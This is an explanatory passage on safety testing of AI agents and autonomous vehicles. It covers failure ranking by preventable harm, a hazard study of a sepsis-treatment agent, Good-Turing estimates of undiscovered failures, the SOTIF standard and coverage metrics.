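Combining methods helps most when they miss different failures. Two methods that each find 60 percent of the kinds of failure in an agent will together find 84 percent if their misses are unrelated, but only 60 percent if they miss the same ones. A predictor trained on past failures and a replay of those failures are a weak combination because they tend to miss the same kinds. Adding hand-written tests or a freshly trained opponent would probably reveal more. All seven approaches, though, can only choose among situations that the test environment can produce.

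### When good criteria disagree

Suppose a search finds four kinds of failure in a delivery robot, and the developer has time to study only one thoroughly. The developer assigned the harm scores below, with 1 for an inconvenience and 1,000 for a serious injury. Expected harm is the number of times a failure occurs multiplied by its harm score.

| Failure | Per million trips | Harm each time | Expected harm | Share the robot could prevent | Preventable harm |
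|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks a doorway | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 100 percent | 2,000 |
| Scrapes a parked bicycle | 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 100 percent | 3,000 |
| Rolls into the road | 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 100 percent | 4,000 |
| Is hit by a speeding cyclist | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 5 percent | 500 |

The blocked doorway is the most frequent case and rolling into the road is the least frequent, but rolling into the road ranks first by preventable harm. The collision with the cyclist has the highest expected harm but the lowest preventable harm. The ranking by preventable harm depends on numbers that nobody knows well. The scraped bicycle would rank above rolling into the road if it counted as 20 instead of 10, or if the robot rolled into the road only twice per million trips.

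Liu's ranking of driving events has the same difficulty, because it adds five kinds of risk with adjustable weights. Liu recommends setting the weights from traffic rules, vehicle limits and accident statistics, which makes them less arbitrary, but accident statistics contain little data on the rarest events. It is safer to test every severe failure that the agent could prevent, however rare it seems, and to use expected harm only to divide the remaining testing time.

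Counting unpreventable failures against an agent distorts an audit. To check whether failures were preventable, Lin and colleagues trained other agents that could pass the tests their main agents had failed. If no agent or person can pass a test, retraining will not help, but the result may still matter. For example, a robot that cannot avoid speeding cyclists on a certain path could take another route.

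A developer looking for faults to repair needs different kinds of failure, while one estimating a failure rate or retraining the agent may need many examples of the same kind. Which method finds the most varied failures also depends on how finely the tester sorts them. When Xu and colleagues ranked random driving configurations and sorted the resulting failures into a few broad groups, several older predictors covered more groups than DreamTest, but DreamTest covered more when the groups were finer.

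Realistic tests are slow to find failures that matter, while many of the failures found by contrived tests may never happen in use. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a compromise. Testers use combinatorial testing to choose which ranges of values to combine, then draw exact values from those ranges according to how common they are on real roads. The resulting combinations can be unusual even though each value is believable. The method does not show how often a combination occurs, so testers have to estimate that separately before deciding how much a failure matters.

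### Four hazards for a sepsis-treatment agent

Experts can also name dangerous actions before anyone looks at how an agent behaves. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The AI Clinician is a reinforcement-learning agent that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. It learned from intensive-care records, with a positive reward if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and a negative reward if not.

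Because there is no good simulator of sepsis in which to search for failures, the researchers considered how a doctor could give too little or too much of each drug, and used medical literature and expert opinion to define four hazards. The table shows how often the conditions for each hazard arose among 984,269 decision points in the records, and how often doctors then made the hazardous decision. Pressures are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure roughly indicates how much fluid a patient has in circulation.

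| Hazardous decision | Patient's condition | Decision points | Doctors took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Mean blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 53.7 percent |
| Maximum vasopressor | Mean blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5 percent |
| No fluid | Blood pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | 661 | 53.8 percent |
| Maximum fluid | Blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | 9,409 | 37.4 percent |

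The third condition is so rare that a random sample of 1,000 decision points would have about a 50% chance of containing no cases of it. Because the researchers defined the condition in advance, they could examine all 661 cases.

Doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions in total, and the AI Clinician would have made 20,079, or about 7 percent fewer. (The doctors' counts for each hazard add up to 22,489, so either some decisions fall under two hazards or one figure is wrong.) The agent did better on three of the hazards, and the difference on the third hazard in the table was not statistically significant. Medicine has no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison with a range of thresholds and reached the same conclusion.

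They then retrained the agent with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision in the records, a figure they found by trial and error. The retrained agent would have made 18,929 hazardous decisions, 12 percent fewer than the doctors. The improvement was modest, and the agent still chose the hazardous action at roughly one in eight of the decision points where one was possible.

Festor and colleagues estimated the new policy's value at 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and about 0 for the doctors. They conclude that making the policy safer reduced its performance only slightly. Some drop was inevitable because the new value includes the added penalties, and the drop does not mean that more patients would die. These values are estimates from records of what doctors did, and nobody treated patients according to either policy. The study also did not measure whether patients fared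 worse after the decisions it labelled hazardous.

Some of those decisions were probably right. Doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages, and the data still included some dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors had chosen not to treat. Doctors also left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were otherwise less ill, perhaps because they judged that these patients could tolerate it. Counting such cases as mistakes underrates the doctors and can teach the agent to treat patients who are better off untreated.

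The retrained agent's totals come from its own training data and from the four hazards that its reward penalised. A harder test would use another hospital's records and a hazard that its reward did not penalise. Festor and colleagues mention one such hazard, giving rapid doses of fluid to patients with heart failure.

### Estimating what testing has not found

A tester cannot list the unknown kinds of failure but can estimate how likely the next failure is to be one of them. The method comes from ecology, where researchers ask how many species they have not yet caught. Barakat, in *Towards the absence of bugs*, quotes it from a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. If a tester has seen $n$ failures and $f_1$ kinds of failure exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is

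$$P(\text{next failure is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

To see why, suppose we remove one failure from the list and check whether any of the others are of the same kind. If the tester saw that kind only once, none are, so the removed failure would have been of a new kind. The share of failures for which this is true is $f_1/n$, which is a reasonable guess for the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind.

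Suppose 20,000 plain trips produce 40 failures of ten kinds, which occur 17, 9, 5, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times. Five kinds occurred once, so the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about $5/40$, or 12.5 percent. The chance that the next trip reveals a new kind is about $5/20{,}000$, or 1 in 4,000. A related formula, $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice, gives an estimate of about six kinds still unseen.

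*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these estimates to fuzzing a program that processes images. Each "species" was a path that an input takes through the program's code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would follow a new path was about 7 in a million. No input had crashed the program, and a crash would count as a new species, so 7 in a million was also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

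The estimate depends on how testers define a kind of failure. If they treat every failure as unique, $f_1/n$ is always 1, and if they put all failures in one group, it soon falls to 0. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, point out that the estimate can also exceed 1 when a single run reveals many new things at once, as an episode with several violations can. They count the runs that contain at least one thing seen only once, instead of counting the things themselves. In their tests, the median error was a fifth of the original method's.

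Guided search causes a more serious problem because it uses earlier results to choose later tests, while the Good-Turing estimate assumes that every test comes independently from the same distribution. If the search keeps returning to one failure, few kinds of failure will appear exactly once and the estimate will be near zero, even if a different search would find many more kinds. The delivery robot's 16 failures fell into groups of 13 and 3, which gives an estimate of zero. But a guided search found 14 of them, so the estimate is no evidence that the robot has only two faults.

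A search can also get better at finding new things as it learns. Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that standard estimates then substantially understate the remaining risk, so an engineer who relied on them might stop testing orders of magnitude too early. In Böhme's own, milder example, the counts after one day implied that about 107 paths remained, but the fuzzer found roughly 300 more over the next six days. Testers can avoid the problem by calculating the estimate only from the plain batch, though that batch may contain too few failures to be useful.

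### Unknown hazards and the operating domain

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) is a standard for carmakers that covers hazards arising even when nothing in the vehicle has broken. These hazards come from an incomplete specification or from limits in what the system can perceive or do. The standard explicitly includes the shortcomings of AI algorithms but excludes cyberattacks, so a developer who expects hostile opponents has to deal with them separately.

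*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that ISO's SOTIF standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to make known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover unknown ones. They then have to argue that the chance of meeting an undiscovered hazard is small enough. The standard suggests 16 methods for judging this remaining risk but sets no limit on the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. Its example of an acceptable level is one accident per given number of kilometres, a number the developer would derive from traffic statistics.

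To estimate how often a hazard will arise, developers often need the probability of two things happening together. Suppose 1 percent of trips are in fog and a deer crosses the road on 0.1 percent. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide on 1 trip in 100,000, but if deer are five times as likely to cross in fog, they would coincide on 5. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that the standard requires developers to account for such dependence.

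Repeatedly finding and fixing hazards works well if a few kinds cause most of the risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that it may be too expensive if the risk is spread over a great many rare events. Suppose a million events each cause a car to fail once in 10 billion miles, so together they cause a failure every 10,000 miles. Ten million miles of testing would reveal about 1,000 of them, and fixing those would lower the failure rate by only 0.1 percent. Almost every failure would be the only one of its kind, so the Good-Turing estimate would be close to 1, and a developer who calculated it would know that the fixes had barely reduced the risk.

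Another way to reduce unknown hazards is to restrict where the vehicle drives. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer intends it to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. ISO lists leaving this domain as an example of an event after which the driver or the system may have to take over or bring the vehicle to a safer state. The restriction protects passengers only if the system detects that the vehicle has left the domain. It also doesn't reduce unknown hazards inside the domain, where Waymo's cars encountered school buses and closed lanes.

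The remaining defence is to keep looking for hazards after release. The 2022 edition of the standard added a chapter on monitoring vehicles in use. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft required manufacturers to define the operating domain, investigate and report safety problems on the road, and use them to update their list of hazards, according to Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Monitoring can reveal an unknown hazard only after a vehicle has encountered it.

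### Whether coverage predicts failures in use

A coverage score measures how much of a planned set of conditions the tests have included. *WM-Cov* (2026) calculates one for simulated driving from features such as the operating domain, the interaction between vehicles, the car's behaviour and the type of failure. In simplified form,

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \alpha\sum_d w_d\,\mathrm{Cov}_d + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{pair}},$$

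where $\mathrm{Cov}_d$ is the share of feature $d$'s possible values that the tests include, $w_d$ is that feature's weight, $\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{pair}}$ is the share of selected pairs of values they include, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

A few tests can produce a high score. With ten settings of five values each, five runs can cover every value and 20 percent of the pairs of values from different settings. If $\alpha = 0.5$, the score is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 60$ percent after testing only five of almost ten million configurations. The score also doesn't depend on whether the agent would avoid the hazard in an untested combination, and it leaves out any condition that nobody listed.

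There seems to be no good evidence yet that agents tested with higher coverage fail less often in use. Lin and colleagues provide a limited comparison, because they measured both how evenly each method spread its tests and how many tests it needed to find a failure. Their own method spread its tests most evenly on all four tasks and needed the fewest tests on three. On Mountain Car, however, random testing ranked second for evenness but needed more than 20 times as many tests as MDPFuzz, which concentrated its tests much more. Wide coverage is therefore a sensible precaution when testers do not know where the failures are, but it is a poor substitute for measuring the failure rate.

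A developer with a large fleet could test directly whether coverage scores predict failures by recording each software version's score before release and comparing it with that version's later failures on the road. The comparison would have to allow for differences in mileage and driving conditions, and it would need many versions, since a version with thorough tests may also have had more careful engineers.
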